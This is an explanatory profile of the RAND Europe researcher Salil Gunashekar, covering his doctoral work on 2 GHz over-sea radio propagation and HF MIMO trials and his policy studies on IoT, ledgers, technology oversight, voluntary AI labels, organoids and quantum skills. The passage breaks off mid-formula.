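# Salil Gunashekar: scientific training and career at RAND Europe

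## Physics, informatics and radio engineering in Delhi and Leicester, 2000 to about 2010

Salil Gunashekar is deputy director of the Science and Emerging Technology group at RAND Europe and directs the Quantum Technology Observatory for Policy and Society. His author page on Wonkhe, a British higher-education site, also lists him as a senior research leader at RAND Europe. The institute is the European arm of the US research organisation RAND, and describes itself on the careers site Security Talent as a not-for-profit, nonpartisan policy research body. Outside clients such as the European Commission pay for much of its research, which RAND teams carry out and publish.

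Gunashekar trained in radio engineering before he moved into policy. According to *Dr Salil Gunashekar*, a profile from the Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) in Cambridge, he graduated from the University of Delhi with an honours degree in physics in 2000 and then took an M.Sc. in informatics there. He moved to the University of Leicester in England for a second M.Sc., in information and communications engineering (2003), and a Ph.D. in wireless communications engineering (2006). He also worked at Leicester as a research associate in the Departments of Engineering and Computer Science.

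### A signal past the horizon

The doctoral work dealt with transhorizon paths, meaning radio links whose two ends lie beyond each other's radio horizon. A 2 GHz signal has a wavelength of about 15 cm and travels in something close to a straight line, so the curve of the Earth soon gets in its way. The atmosphere helps a little. Air thins with height, its refractive index falls, and under average conditions this bends the wave gently downwards. Engineers allow for the bending by pretending that the Earth's radius is four thirds of its real value of 6,371 km. On that enlarged Earth an antenna $h$ metres above the sea has its horizon at about $4.12\sqrt{h}$ km, and for a link with an antenna at each end the two distances add up:

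$$d = 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2}\right) \text{ km}$$

Two antennas 10 m above the water therefore reach about 26 km. The longest path Gunashekar studied, from Jersey to Alderney, is 48.5 km, and both antennas would have to be about 35 m above the sea to be within each other's horizon. *The Effect of Refractivity on Propagation at UHF and VHF Frequencies* (Alam, Mufti and colleagues, 2016) gives actual heights for a later Leicester campaign from Jersey, with the 2 GHz transmitter at 16.5 m and the receiver at Portland Bill, on the English coast, at 12 m. Those heights put the horizon at 31 km, while the path was 140 km long.

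Some radio energy reaches beyond the horizon because waves diffract around the bulge of the Earth, but it weakens quickly with distance. Over the sea, waves can often also travel through an evaporation duct, a shallow layer in which the air is very humid at the surface and much drier a few metres up. Water vapour raises the refractive index, so the index drops steeply with height through this layer, which bends a wave down far more than ordinary air does. The wave reflects off the sea, rises, bends down again and so travels on past the horizon.

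To describe it, engineers use modified refractivity, $M$. They take the refractive index in convenient units and add a term that grows with height and cancels the Earth's curvature. Where $M$ stays constant with height, a horizontal ray follows the curve of the sea; where $M$ falls with height, the ray bends down more sharply than the sea curves away. *Deep Learning for Classifying and Characterizing Atmospheric Ducting within the Maritime Setting* (2020) gives a standard profile:

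$$M(z) = M_0 + c\left(z - z_d \ln\frac{z+z_0}{z_0}\right)$$

Here $z$ is height, $M_0$ is the value of $M$ at the surface, $c$ is 0.13 units per metre, $z_0$ is the roughness of the sea (0.00015 m) and $z_d$ is the duct height. The slope of $M$ with height is $c\left(1 - z_d/(z+z_0)\right)$, which is negative below $z_d$, practically zero at $z_d$ and positive above it, so the duct height is the top of the trapping layer. For a 10 m duct, $M$ falls by about 1.8 units between 1 m and 10 m, then regains about 1.2 by 30 m. A taller duct is stronger in that it also affects lower frequencies.

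*Maritime Communications* (2022), a survey of the technology, describes evaporation ducts as almost permanent at sea and on coasts, usually 10 to 20 m high and at most 40 m.

Mobile operators on the coast rely on the horizon when planning their networks. Two transmitters can share a frequency if each is weak enough at the other's receivers, but a duct can carry signals beyond the horizon and cause interference even when the equipment hasn't changed. Gunashekar had in mind GSM and UMTS, the second- and third-generation mobile standards. *Transhorizon radiowave propagation due to evaporation ducting*, an explanatory article, also lists commercial shipping, naval radar and sea rescue among the affected systems. Some of these users may welcome the extra range.

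### Three links in the Channel Islands

*Further Statistics Related to Over-Sea Propagation of UHF Radio Waves* (2007), which Gunashekar wrote with Michael Warrington and David Siddle, his regular co-authors at Leicester, describes the existing statistics for 2 GHz signals over long sea paths in temperate regions as limited. This is partly because measuring from ships is expensive. Fixed sites on land with open water between them avoid that expense. For another Leicester thesis, *The propagation of VHF and UHF radio waves over sea paths*, Sim (2010) used two such paths across the English Channel, about 33 and 48 km long, to collect data in many sea states and kinds of weather.

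The Channel Islands offered the same advantage. With support from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, the Leicester team ran three 2 GHz links there from August 2003 to August 2005. In *An investigation of the propagation of 2 GHz radio waves over sea paths*, Gunashekar (2006) compared the received signal with weather records. On all three paths the signal sometimes rose far above its usual level, mainly in the late afternoon and evening, and mainly in spring and summer. *Signal strength variations at 2 GHz for three sea paths* (Siddle, Warrington and Gunashekar, 2007), the first of two companion papers in *Radio Science*, reported that these enhancements reached up to 30 dB above the mean, a thousandfold increase in power, and lasted for hours or days.

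Published figures for how often enhancements occurred differ, mostly because they measure different things. Siddle and colleagues found that enhancements made up about 5% of the data from the three paths. The second companion paper, *Signal strength variations at 2 GHz for three sea paths* (Gunashekar, Warrington and colleagues, 2007), gives about 8% of the time, but for the 48.5 km path alone. If the three links contributed similar amounts of data and the team used one definition throughout, the two shorter paths must have averaged about 3.5%.

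*Transhorizon propagation over the sea* (Siddle, Warrington and Gunashekar, 2006), which the same team presented at a conference in November 2006, had reported a third figure, with enhancements for "up to 12%" of the time. That is an upper limit and the others are averages, but it is still hard to reconcile with the 8% on the longest path. The most likely explanation is a different cut-off for what counted as an enhancement. Each of these percentages is best read as an order of magnitude.

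Siddle and colleagues compared the distribution of their measurements with predictions from Recommendation P.1546-2, the second revision of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) method for estimating signal strength over a given distance. The ITU is the United Nations agency that coordinates radio spectrum. The measured gap between the median and the upper decile (the level the signal exceeds for a tenth of the time) was much smaller than predicted, and the gap between the upper decile and the upper percentile was much larger.

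In the conference paper, Siddle and colleagues found that the observed median was some 10 to 15 dB above the prediction, or 10 to 30 times the power, while the upper decile agreed reasonably well. Across the two papers, the ITU method seems to have underestimated both the everyday signal and the strongest 1%, which matters most for interference.

### What the duct explains

The team's modelling suggests that something other than evaporation ducts causes the 30 dB surges.

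The team first modelled the refractivity above the sea, which is hard to measure directly near the surface. They used the Paulus-Jeske model, one of a family of models that calculate the duct from bulk measurements such as air temperature and humidity. It caps the duct's height at 40 m. They then put the resulting profile into the parabolic equation method, which calculates how a wave moves through air whose refractive index varies. According to Alam and colleagues, who later used the same method, it simplifies Maxwell's equations by assuming that the energy stays within a narrow cone around the direction of travel. In their version, the computer advances the field a short step, adjusts its phase for the refractive index at each height, and repeats until the wave reaches the receiver.

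Using Paulus-Jeske profiles as input, Gunashekar and colleagues confirmed that the evaporation duct influenced normal reception. Ducting and diffraction together appeared to dominate most of the time. But the evaporation duct is almost always present, so it is unlikely to cause enhancements that occur only 8% of the time. To explain these, they needed additional layers higher up that either trapped the wave or bent it unusually strongly (super-refraction). They verified that such layers were present and modelled their effect "with reasonable success", which leaves some of the behaviour unexplained. In the thesis, Gunashekar connects the enhancements with changing weather, such as high-pressure systems.

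He returned to the evaporation duct in a later paper on a sea path of about 50 km. In *Long-term statistics related to evaporation duct propagation of 2 GHz radio waves*, Gunashekar, Warrington and Siddle (2010) examined the strengths and weaknesses of a widely used duct model under particular atmospheric conditions. They also related the changing height of the duct to the heights of the antennas, since an antenna may be inside the duct at one hour and above it at another, and they linked their work to ITU regulation.

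Mufti (2012) later measured signals over the same waters for *Investigation into the Effects of the Troposphere on Vhf and Uhf Radio Propagation*, a Leicester thesis that Warrington and Siddle supervised. For more than a year, Mufti recorded signals from Jersey at Alderney, 50 km away, and at Portland, 140 km away. The daily and seasonal pattern matched the earlier results, but enhancements were present 12% to 21% of the time, well above the earlier figures. Mufti also found signs of super-refraction and ducting between 52 and 84 m for considerable periods. Evaporation ducts do not reach that high, so this supports the idea of extra layers aloft. Enhancements at the two receivers did not always coincide, which creates a risk of interference because a distant unwanted signal can strengthen while the wanted one stays at its normal level.

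Alam and colleagues then tested whether adding an evaporation duct to the model improved its match with a year of measurements on the 140 km path. At 2 GHz it did not. The best annual correlation between modelled and measured loss was 0.20, from the model without a duct. This is weak evidence against the duct's influence, because even the best version of the model explained very little, and the added ducts had fixed heights of 10, 20 or 30 m, whereas a real duct changes from hour to hour. The path is also nearly three times as long as Gunashekar's longest. I think his finding about ordinary reception at 48.5 km still holds, but I would caution against extending it to much greater distances.

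### Several antennas on shortwave

After his doctorate, Gunashekar moved to lower frequencies, working on high frequency (HF) or shortwave radio, from 3 to 30 MHz. HF signals routinely travel beyond the horizon because the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, reflects them back to Earth, but their data rate is low. The Leicester group, with colleagues at Durham and Rennes and funding from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, investigated raising the rate with multiple-input multiple-output (MIMO) techniques, which use several antennas at both ends of the link and send a different stream of data from each transmitting antenna.

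The streams share one frequency, so every receiving antenna picks up a mixture of all of them. Separating them is like solving simultaneous equations. Two antennas that receive different mixtures supply two equations for two unknowns. If their signals rise and fall together, the second equation repeats the first, and the extra antenna adds little beyond a stronger signal. MIMO therefore depends on low correlation between antennas. Shortwave looked promising because a signal usually arrives by several routes at once, after one or more reflections from different layers of the ionosphere, and because the Earth's magnetic field splits each wave into two components that take separate paths.

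Gunashekar, Warrington and colleagues (2009), in *Investigations into the feasibility of multiple input multiple output techniques within the HF band*, report trials between September 2007 and September 2008 over 255 km, from Durham to Bruntingthorpe near Leicester. The system could use up to four transmitting and eight receiving antennas, and mostly ran at about 5.255 MHz, a wavelength of 57 m. Each transmitter sent a plain carrier wave, 10 to 20 Hz away from its neighbour so that the receivers could tell the signals apart. To check that these offsets did not cause differences in fading, the team sent all the frequencies from one antenna and found that they faded identically.

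From the measured channel they calculated capacity, the theoretical ceiling on the data rate for each hertz of bandwidth:

$$C = \log_2 \det\left(I + \frac{\rho}{N_t} H H^*\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the signal-to-noise ratio, $N_t$ is the number of transmitting antennas, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $H$ is the matrix of measured paths from each transmitter to each receiver, with conjugate transpose $H^*$. The table below compares the team's estimates for one typical minute on 2 November 2007, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, with the formula's two extremes when the average path gain is one. The extremes are antennas that all receive the same signal and streams that are perfectly separable.

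| Antennas at each end | Identical signals | Estimate from the trial | Perfectly separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | about 10 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 19.9 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 23.6 | 29.9 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 29.3 | 39.9 |

*Capacity in bits per second per hertz.*

The link's calculated capacity nearly tripled with four antennas at each end instead of one. These capacities are limits computed from carrier waves, and nobody sent data over the link at such rates.

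The practical obstacle was space. Signals received on antennas of the same type become less correlated as the antennas are moved apart, but at a wavelength of 57 m the spacing needed can take up a field. The receiving site had an L-shaped array with 40 m arms. In the same one-minute record, correlations along the arm pointing towards Durham fell to between 0.30 and 0.60 at the full 40 m, while those along the other arm fell much more slowly. Gunashekar and colleagues concluded that spaced arrays might at times need considerably more room than this. In September 2008 they instead tried three loops, each about 1 m across, mounted at right angles to one another on a single mast, and got capacities very similar to those from the spaced antennas.

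Gunashekar, Warrington and colleagues followed this up with experiments from January to June 2009, reported in *MIMO communications within the HF band using compact antenna arrays* (2010). They took a correlation of 0.7 as the usual threshold below which engineers treat two signals as independent, though they noted that higher values are often acceptable. On 19 June the two upright loops of the compact array had mean correlations of 0.58 and 0.42 for the two transmissions, compared with 0.82 and 0.72 for a pair of crossed wire antennas that each used about 34 m of wire. Another pair of loops averaged 0.81 and 0.77, but the small array was still a fair substitute for the large one. A compact transmitting array, tested in March, also did better than the long wires at all eight receiving antennas, though often by modest margins.

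They concluded that compact arrays of mixed antennas can replace large, widely spaced ones, provided the signal travels by enough separate routes through the ionosphere. An experiment on 29 January 2009 showed the importance of that condition. For the first quarter of an hour there were about five routes between Durham and Bruntingthorpe, and most correlations between the receiving antennas stayed below 0.4. The number of routes then dropped to two for most of the remaining time. From then on the correlations almost always exceeded 0.8, and the estimated capacity fell even though the antennas still in use had not changed. The route counts are approximate because they came from a sounding station at Chilton, 215 km from the midpoint of the link, which took a reading every ten minutes.

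## Joining RAND Europe and policy studies up to 2022

By the spring of 2013, about three years after the second of the shortwave papers, Gunashekar was doing policy research at RAND Europe. His biographies give neither the date he joined nor his first post there. In an April 2023 conference announcement, *Salil Gunashekar Deputy Director (Science and Emerging Technology), RAND Europe*, Helsel (2023) credits him with over a decade of work in public policy research, so he had started that work by early 2013. He was also one of nine contributors to a RAND study, *Europe's policy options for a dynamic and trustworthy development* (Schindler, Cave and colleagues, 2013). AALEP's *Internet of Things and Policy Options* dates the study's final report to 31 May 2013. The Leicester shortwave experiments ran until June 2009, so he probably moved to RAND Europe between then and the spring of 2013.

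Gunashekar was a senior analyst in October 2016, according to the press release *BCS and IoTUK Report Calls For Development of Internet of Things Policy*. An undated CSaP profile, written before he held his present titles, lists him as a Research Leader. That is normally the higher grade, so the profile is probably later than the press release. In the preface to a study of artificial intelligence (AI), RAND Europe (2022) lists him as Associate Research Group Director for Science and Emerging Technology.

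### Research about research

According to CSaP, his clients in Brussels up to that point were the European Parliament and the European Commission, including its directorates for research and for digital technology. His British clients were several universities, the Higher Education Funding Council for England and the Department of Health. Several of these clients fund or carry out research, and part of his work for such clients was about research itself.

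Research impact evaluation examines what research has changed outside universities. The 2014 Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades British universities' research and directs public money towards the best of it, scored impact for the first time. The funding councils for England, Scotland and Wales asked RAND Europe to review how universities had prepared their impact submissions and how the process could improve. Gunashekar co-wrote *Preparing impact submissions for REF 2014* (Manville, Morgan Jones and colleagues, 2015) with six others. The companion volume of findings is dated June 2014, six months before the universities received their grades, so the team reviewed the preparation without knowing how the submissions would score.

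Bibliometrics measures research by counting publications and citations, usually adjusting for field because a typical paper in cell biology is cited far more often than one in mathematics. In *How Do NIHR Peer Review Panels Use Bibliometric Information*, Gunashekar, Wooding and Guthrie (2017) studied how panels that award grants at the National Institute for Health Research, a public funder of health research, use these figures. They interviewed ten members of three panels and examined the bibliometric information the panels had received. Ten interviews can show the different ways panel members use the figures, but not how common each use is. The interviews also rely on members' own accounts of what influenced them.

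CSaP also lists work on open science, the practice of making papers and data freely available, and on technology foresight. Foresight is the structured study of several ways a technology might develop, so that policymakers can prepare for more than one of them.

### Connected objects, ledgers and oversight

The 2013 report covered the Internet of Things, the network of physical objects, from electricity meters to vehicles, that carry sensors and chips and exchange data over the internet. The subject was related to his earlier one, since many of these objects communicate by radio. The European Commission wanted help devising a policy. According to RAND Europe, the team assessed developments in the EU, China, Japan and the United States, checked which of the resulting problems EU policy already addressed, and weighed options for filling the gaps.

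The team found that the information needed to track the technology was fragmented and hard to use, and suggested that this might explain slow progress. They wanted the Commission to coordinate the policy debate, support digital literacy and fund research on privacy, identification and ethics. *RAND Europe's new publication*, a notice about the report, describes this as a "soft law" approach, which relies on monitoring and encouragement more than on binding rules. Support for an ethical charter was patchy, so the team proposed a European "Ethical Tech" brand as an interim measure. The brand resembles the AI labels that Gunashekar studied nine years later, but the report had nine contributors from RAND Europe and three other firms, so it is unclear whether he had any part in the idea.

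He was first author of the next report on the subject, *Accelerating the Internet of Things in the UK* (Gunashekar, Spisak and colleagues, 2016). The promotional programme IoTUK and BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, commissioned it to provide evidence for policy on the technology's development and adoption in the UK. The team took a bottom-up approach, using case studies of businesses that had adopted connected devices and a survey of informed technology users.

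The two groups saw the state's role differently. Innovators had mixed views on whether public policy could speed up the market. The difficulty of showing a sustainable business model with a solid return held them back, and they sometimes found it hard to combine security with speed. Survey respondents thought the public sector could do more, above all by making systems work together and investing in skills, and they saw privacy and security as the main barriers to adoption. Public purchasing is one way to reconcile the two views, because a government that buys connected systems creates demand without having to design the market. Gunashekar and colleagues favoured using the technology in public services but warned that procurement must leave room for the small firms that lead the field. The survey covered people who already knew about the technology, so it is a poor guide to what the general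 public wanted.

The press release *BCS and IoTUK Report Calls For Development of Internet of Things Policy* quotes Gunashekar in more general terms on the "positive benefits" the technology could bring to society and the economy, and on the variety of issues that could affect its development.

*Distributed Ledger Technologies/Blockchain* (Deshpande, Stewart and colleagues, 2017), for which Gunashekar was the corresponding author, also covered making separate systems work together, among other problems. A distributed ledger is a record of transactions held in many places at once. Blockchain, the best-known kind, stores transactions in linked blocks and underlies the cryptocurrency Bitcoin. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, asked which parts of the technology might need standards. It wanted the answer for its own strategy and for talks at the International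 Organization for Standardization, which had just set up a committee on the subject.

RAND Europe's *The Potential Role of Standards* describes the work as a rapid scoping study. The team reviewed the literature, then checked its findings in interviews with people from industry, government, universities and the third sector. It found that businesses were often unsure what a ledger would do better than their existing systems. Users did not agree on terminology, the legal force of "smart contracts" (agreements that software carries out automatically) was unclear, and incompatible ledgers threatened to split the market. Interviewees broadly agreed that standards could help, but not on which ones or when. The most promising areas for standards included shared vocabulary, security, privacy, digital identity and tracing where goods come from.

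The team also thought standards could make ledgers interoperable, but cautioned that it might be too early for technical standards. These findings are hard to reconcile, because ledgers can't exchange records until their builders agree on technical matters such as data formats. Starting with standards for vocabulary would be a cautious approach, since they commit nobody to a design. The warning about timing is perhaps the more informative finding, because a standards body paid for the study and was likely to welcome the conclusion that standards are useful.

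*Oversight of emerging science and technology* (Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues, 2019) widened the question from standards to oversight as a whole, meaning the laws, guidelines, official bodies and voluntary rules that together govern a technology. The study, carried out for Wellcome, a charity that funds health research, examined ten cases from different countries, periods and fields. It drew eight lessons, which RAND Europe lists as follows: oversight should be balanced, diverse and suited to its context, anticipatory, adaptable and collaborative, and should take initiative, embrace communication and engage with the public.

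These qualities are hard to achieve together, though few people would object to any one of them. A regulator that acts early has less time to consult, and rules that change often are harder to explain. Ten chosen cases can illustrate such lessons, but they can't establish that these qualities made oversight succeed. Wellcome evidently still found the study useful, since the downloads accompanying its later blueprint for UK oversight of new technologies include a review of past and present efforts that appears to be this study.

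### Voluntary labels and codes for AI

The 2022 study examined self-regulatory mechanisms for AI, meaning the labels, certificates and codes of conduct that organisations adopt voluntarily. Gunashekar wrote it with Camilla d'Angelo, Isabel Flanagan, Immaculate Dadiso Motsi-Omoijiade and Mann Virdee. They worked on it while the EU was debating the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. Before drafting the Act, the Commission had considered a voluntary EU labelling scheme, but it preferred binding requirements for high-risk systems and codes of conduct for the rest.

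Microsoft commissioned the study. RAND Europe states that it had "full editorial control and independence of the analyses performed and presented", that the report was peer reviewed under RAND's quality standards, and that it should not be taken as a commercial endorsement. Both reviewers named in the preface worked at RAND Europe. Microsoft develops and sells AI systems, so it had a stake in how far voluntary schemes could replace law. If this influenced the findings, the effect is not obvious, since the summary lists nine challenges and six opportunities.

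The team first interviewed people who knew the field to help decide what to cover. They then reviewed the literature, held more interviews and ran a crowdsourcing exercise to gather contributions from a wider group of experts. The mechanisms they found came from companies, public bodies and charities in many countries. Some were only proposals, others were in operation, and many were not yet widely accepted.

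RAND Europe sorts them into two groups. Labels, certificates, trust marks and seals set a standard and criteria for an AI application, and someone then assesses the application against them, generally in an audit. Codes of conduct and ethics set out principles for organisations that develop or buy AI. A buyer can therefore learn from a label how a particular product was assessed, but from a code only what an organisation has promised. How far the buyer can rely on that promise depends on whether anyone checks that the organisation keeps it.

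The codes and labels were meant to raise trust in systems that outsiders find hard to inspect. The team thought that labels could also let buyers compare products, which might increase competition and eventually produce an industry-wide standard. They expected codes and labels to strengthen relations between firms along the AI supply chain and to bring human oversight back into automated processes. They presented all of these as effects the mechanisms "could" have. The team gathered documents and expert opinion, but few schemes were in wide use, so there was little experience to test these expectations against.

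### How a label is awarded, and how it can fail

To illustrate the difficulties, imagine a ten-person firm that sells software for ranking job applications and wants a label for fair treatment of men and women. Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024), a later paper with no connection to RAND, sets out a two-step procedure in which the developer assesses its own system and an accredited body then checks it. Suppose the label requires the software to shortlist women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The firm tests the software on 1,000 applications from each group, and it shortlists 200 men and 170 women, a ratio of 85%. The accredited body confirms the result, and the firm gets its label.

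A customer then uses the software for a popular job and raises the cut-off until only 50 of 1,000 men pass. If the scores of men and women follow bell curves of equal width, with the same small difference in average score as before, about 39 women now pass and the ratio falls to 78%. The same software now fails the test on which its label is based. RAND Europe identifies this kind of problem when it notes that the effect of an AI system depends on its goals and on how an organisation uses it, as well as on the technology.

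Cost is another concern, because if an assessment costs €20,000, a firm with 100 customers must recover €200 from each, while a competitor with 10,000 customers needs €2 from each. AI products also change quickly, and a major update may require a new assessment. The RAND team warned that the burden could discourage smaller businesses, and suggested innovative approaches to assessment that would be cheaper and more adaptable.

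Even firms that can afford a label gain little from it if the auditing is weak. Suppose half of all such products deserve the label and all of those get it. If auditors also wrongly pass 10% of the rest, 91% of labelled products deserve their label. If they pass 60% of the rest, the share drops to 63%, not much better than the 50% a buyer would get by ignoring labels. Auditors may well become more lenient when the firms they assess choose and pay them. The team's answer was to involve an independent and reputable organisation, though they counted transparent third-party auditing among the things that are hard to secure.

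Too many labels can do similar damage even when every audit is strict. If five schemes each wrongly pass an undeserving product 10% of the time, independently of one another, a firm that submits such a product to all five has a 41% chance of getting at least one label. If every firm with an undeserving product did this, and buyers could not tell the schemes apart, only 71% of labelled products would deserve a label, down from 91% with a single scheme. Real auditors would tend to spot the same faults, which would reduce the effect. RAND Europe lists the large number of initiatives as a threat to trust, and the team saw a growing need to coordinate and harmonise them.

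The team also advised combining different tools for different uses instead of looking for one that suits everything. This is compatible with their earlier advice if each scheme covers a different area, with one label for hiring software, say, and another for medical devices. Rival labels confuse buyers when they cover the same product. The team also wanted designers to involve people from many disciplines, and the people running the schemes to share what they learned and evaluate the schemes' effects over time.

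On 27 April 2022 RAND Europe held a virtual roundtable on the findings with policymakers, researchers and industry representatives. They discussed how practical the various tools were, with the draft AI Act as background. The same five authors published a summary of the themes to inform a fast-moving policy debate.

### What became law

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission now describes four levels of risk, and the Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. From 2 December 2027, providers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and border control must assess and reduce risks, use high-quality data, keep logs and documentation, and provide for human oversight before they put a system on the market. The Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example, so the invented firm would have to meet these requirements whether or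 not it had a label.

Voluntary schemes are still used, but mostly for lower-risk AI systems or to support binding rules. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office and the member states encourage codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 95*). Another code helps firms comply with a legal duty to mark AI-generated content. It adds no obligations of its own, and according to the European Commission its signatories may get a simpler way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission listed 266 signatories in July 2026. The prospect of simpler compliance with the law gives firms an incentive to join, and the RAND team had counted the lack of such an incentive among the main weaknesses of voluntary schemes.

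## As deputy director: technology oversight, quantum technology and AI, 2023 to 2026

Gunashekar had risen from associate director to deputy director of RAND Europe's Science and Emerging Technology group by April 2023, when a conference announcement listed him as deputy director. He is also a senior research leader.

Gunashekar has also had two titles in quantum technology. An undated conference programme from Alpha Events lists him as RAND Europe's quantum technology policy lead. RAND Europe's *Frontiers of Technology Hub*, a web page listing publications up to July 2026, names him as director of the Quantum Technology Observatory for Policy and Society (QTOPS). The observatory may be fairly new, since his byline on a February 2026 article omits it, though bylines often shorten titles. RAND Europe's *AI in research*, which describes a survey under way in September 2026, gives him the same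 titles as the hub's page, so he had probably not changed jobs by then.

RAND Europe's *Science and Emerging Technology* describes the aim of this work as helping clients get the most social and economic benefit from science and technology, while using regulation and contact with the people concerned to limit unintended harm. Staff at the Frontiers of Technology Hub, a programme on AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, study what each field is good for, how to oversee and prepare for it, and what happens when the fields combine. Recent clients and collaborators include the UK's science ministry and Foreign Office, the European Commission, the OECD, Wellcome and Microsoft.

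The hub's page presents Gunashekar alongside Sana Zakaria, RAND Europe's director of emerging technology and resilience, who leads the hub according to her Cambridge profile. His position there does not make him an author of everything the hub publishes on AI.

### Oversight of organoids, embryos and brain devices

Zakaria was the first-named author, and Gunashekar the last, of a two-part study that RAND published in 2024. Wellcome commissioned it and had also paid for the 2019 oversight study. According to RAND Europe's *State-of-play and future trends on the development of oversight frameworks*, the first part reviews the science in four fields and the second examines how different countries oversee them. The fields are engineering biology (redesigning living systems or building new ones), human embryology, neurotechnology and organoids (small lab-grown tissues that imitate an organ). The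 team also considered how data platforms and the use of AI as a research tool affect all four.

Eleven people wrote each part, according to the citations on a RAND Europe staff page. Their names are not in alphabetical order, so the order presumably means something. In laboratory science the senior researcher who supervised the work is usually listed last, which would suit a deputy director. But RAND may not follow that custom, and his name came first on the 2019 study. The order doesn't show which passages or conclusions were his, so the findings can only be credited to the whole team.

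The team combined desk research, interviews and case studies with scientific publication statistics, an analysis of strengths and weaknesses, and an online exercise that gathered experts' judgements. They produced 16 overviews covering the UK, the US, the EU and international forums, probably one for each field in each setting, and 12 case studies from around the world. This evidence base is much wider than the ten cases of 2019. However, the team chose notable examples of oversight, which may be poor evidence of how ordinary rules work.

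*State-of-play and future trends* covers rules ranging from treaties to voluntary codes, and the difficulties differ by field. *Regulating emerging technologies* (2024), a blog post that reproduces the key findings, gives the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act as an example of a law that has become dated, because its drafters did not have AI-based embryo selection in mind. Engineering biology has many sets of rules, which differ between countries. For neurotechnology, the team wanted international guidelines against misuse and closer monitoring of devices after they go on sale, and pointed to Chile's "neurorights" as a model.

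There are no rules specific to organoids. Suppose a patient donates cells for research into Parkinson's disease, and a laboratory turns them into stem cells and grows a brain organoid. Five years later, another laboratory wants to connect the organoid to a computer chip. General rules on stem cells and human tissue cover the donation, but they may not settle whether the new experiment is acceptable or whether the patient agreed to it.

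Asking the donor again would be most respectful, but the laboratory may have lost touch with them. A form that permits any future research avoids this problem, but the donor then has to approve experiments that nobody has thought of yet. Vázquez makes the same point in *Is policy keeping up with science and technology breakthroughs?*, a commentary for Wellcome, about stem cells, which are unspecialised when donated, so it is hard to say what they will become. The RAND team saw growing interest in Japan's "consent-to-govern" approach, in which the donor accepts a system for making later decisions instead of a fixed list of uses. How well this protects the patient in the example depends on who makes those decisions and whether they would ever refuse.

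Vázquez reports that some scientists worry brain organoids could in theory become conscious, a concern that donor consent would not resolve. Vázquez also describes fears that, without specific rules, researchers might misread or ignore the general ones, or that the uncertainty might stop useful research.

Later work supports the team's diagnosis. A British working group recommended ways to govern brain organoids in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026), published 17 months after the oversight report. The group's chair, the law professor Emily Jackson, said in a council statement that the proposed guidance would help fill "an immediate governance gap". The council also wanted to find out whether the public thinks there are limits that the research should not cross.

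The RAND team set out eight priorities. Several resemble the lessons of the 2019 study, but the two studies had the same client and at least one author in common, so their agreement counts for less than it would between independent studies. One priority is to harmonise rules across borders, which can make the rules less adaptable, since a rule is slow to change once twenty governments have agreed on it.

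The most concrete proposal is to map the oversight process, so that researchers can see which rules apply at each stage of a project. Vázquez expects the maps to cut the time scientists spend on administration. They would help most where the rules are scattered but compatible, because a map would show a conflict between two countries' rules but not resolve it. The UK is trying another method for engineering biology, a regulatory "sandbox" in which regulators and scientists test rules on a small scale before applying them nationally.

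### Who will build quantum technology

Quantum technology uses the behaviour of matter and energy at the smallest scales, where a particle can be in a combination of several states at once (superposition) and separated particles can remain linked (entanglement). The European Parliament's *Quantum act* (2026), a briefing for its members, divides the field into computing (processing information), communication (transmitting it) and sensing (measuring physical quantities).

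Gunashekar's main publication on quantum technology is about the people the industry needs. *Navigating skills and talent development for quantum technology* (Gunashekar and Chis, 2025) reports on a roundtable that RAND Europe and the Novo Nordisk Foundation held with researchers, companies and policymakers. Co-author Teodora Chis is a senior analyst at RAND Europe. RAND Europe ran the event through the Frontiers of Technology Hub, so the report should not count as output of QTOPS. The observatory's name suggests the wider task of following how quantum technology develops and what it means for policy and society.

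Participants saw problems with the number of skilled people, their expertise and their location, which call for different remedies. For example, a country might train plenty of physicists but lack engineers who can keep a quantum chip close to absolute zero, or it might have both, but all in one city. The industry also draws on a growing range of disciplines, and one of the report's eight policy considerations is to broaden the range of skills.

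Universities are adding degree programmes and companies are producing their own teaching material, but Gunashekar and Chis still advise patience, with training at several levels of education. The advice to be patient is reasonable, because a student who began a three-year degree in autumn 2025 and followed it with a four-year doctorate would finish in 2032. An engineer who already works with lasers could retrain much sooner, which supports the flexible learning routes they also recommend. They also propose local initiatives, public outreach and attention to the public interest. They suggest that the eight considerations could form the basis of a "Quantum Technology Skills Charter", a joint statement of intent by public bodies, companies and charities.

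A roundtable is a good way to find out what worries people in a field, but it can't measure a shortage. The participants also had reasons to want more public effort on training. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has funded and invested in Danish quantum technology since 2019, and companies gain when someone else pays to train their future staff. The shortage may still be real, but a government would need figures on vacancies and graduates before deciding how much to spend.

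### Five uses, and what they depend on

In *Five Ways Quantum Technology Could Shape Everyday Life* (2026), first published in The Conversation, Gunashekar and his colleagues Urwick and Chis describe possible uses in drug and materials research, sensing, logistics and finance, secure communication, and AI. Quantum sensors could guide a submarine without GPS by measuring small variations in the Earth's magnetic and gravitational fields. Quantum technology might also help a rail network reorganise itself before one delay causes others.

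They attribute quantum computers' advantage to their ability to explore many solutions at once, which is a common simplification. A machine with $n$ qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, can hold a combination of $2^n$ states, but measuring it yields only one of them. An algorithm must therefore cancel out wrong answers and make the right one more likely before the measurement, and how well that works depends on the problem.

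Chemistry is a promising case. Electrons in a molecule obey quantum mechanics themselves, so qubits can represent their joint state directly, while an exact description on an ordinary computer soon becomes enormous. Logistics is less certain. When a search among $N$ options has no pattern to exploit, the best possible quantum method is Grover's algorithm, which takes about

$$\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{N}$$

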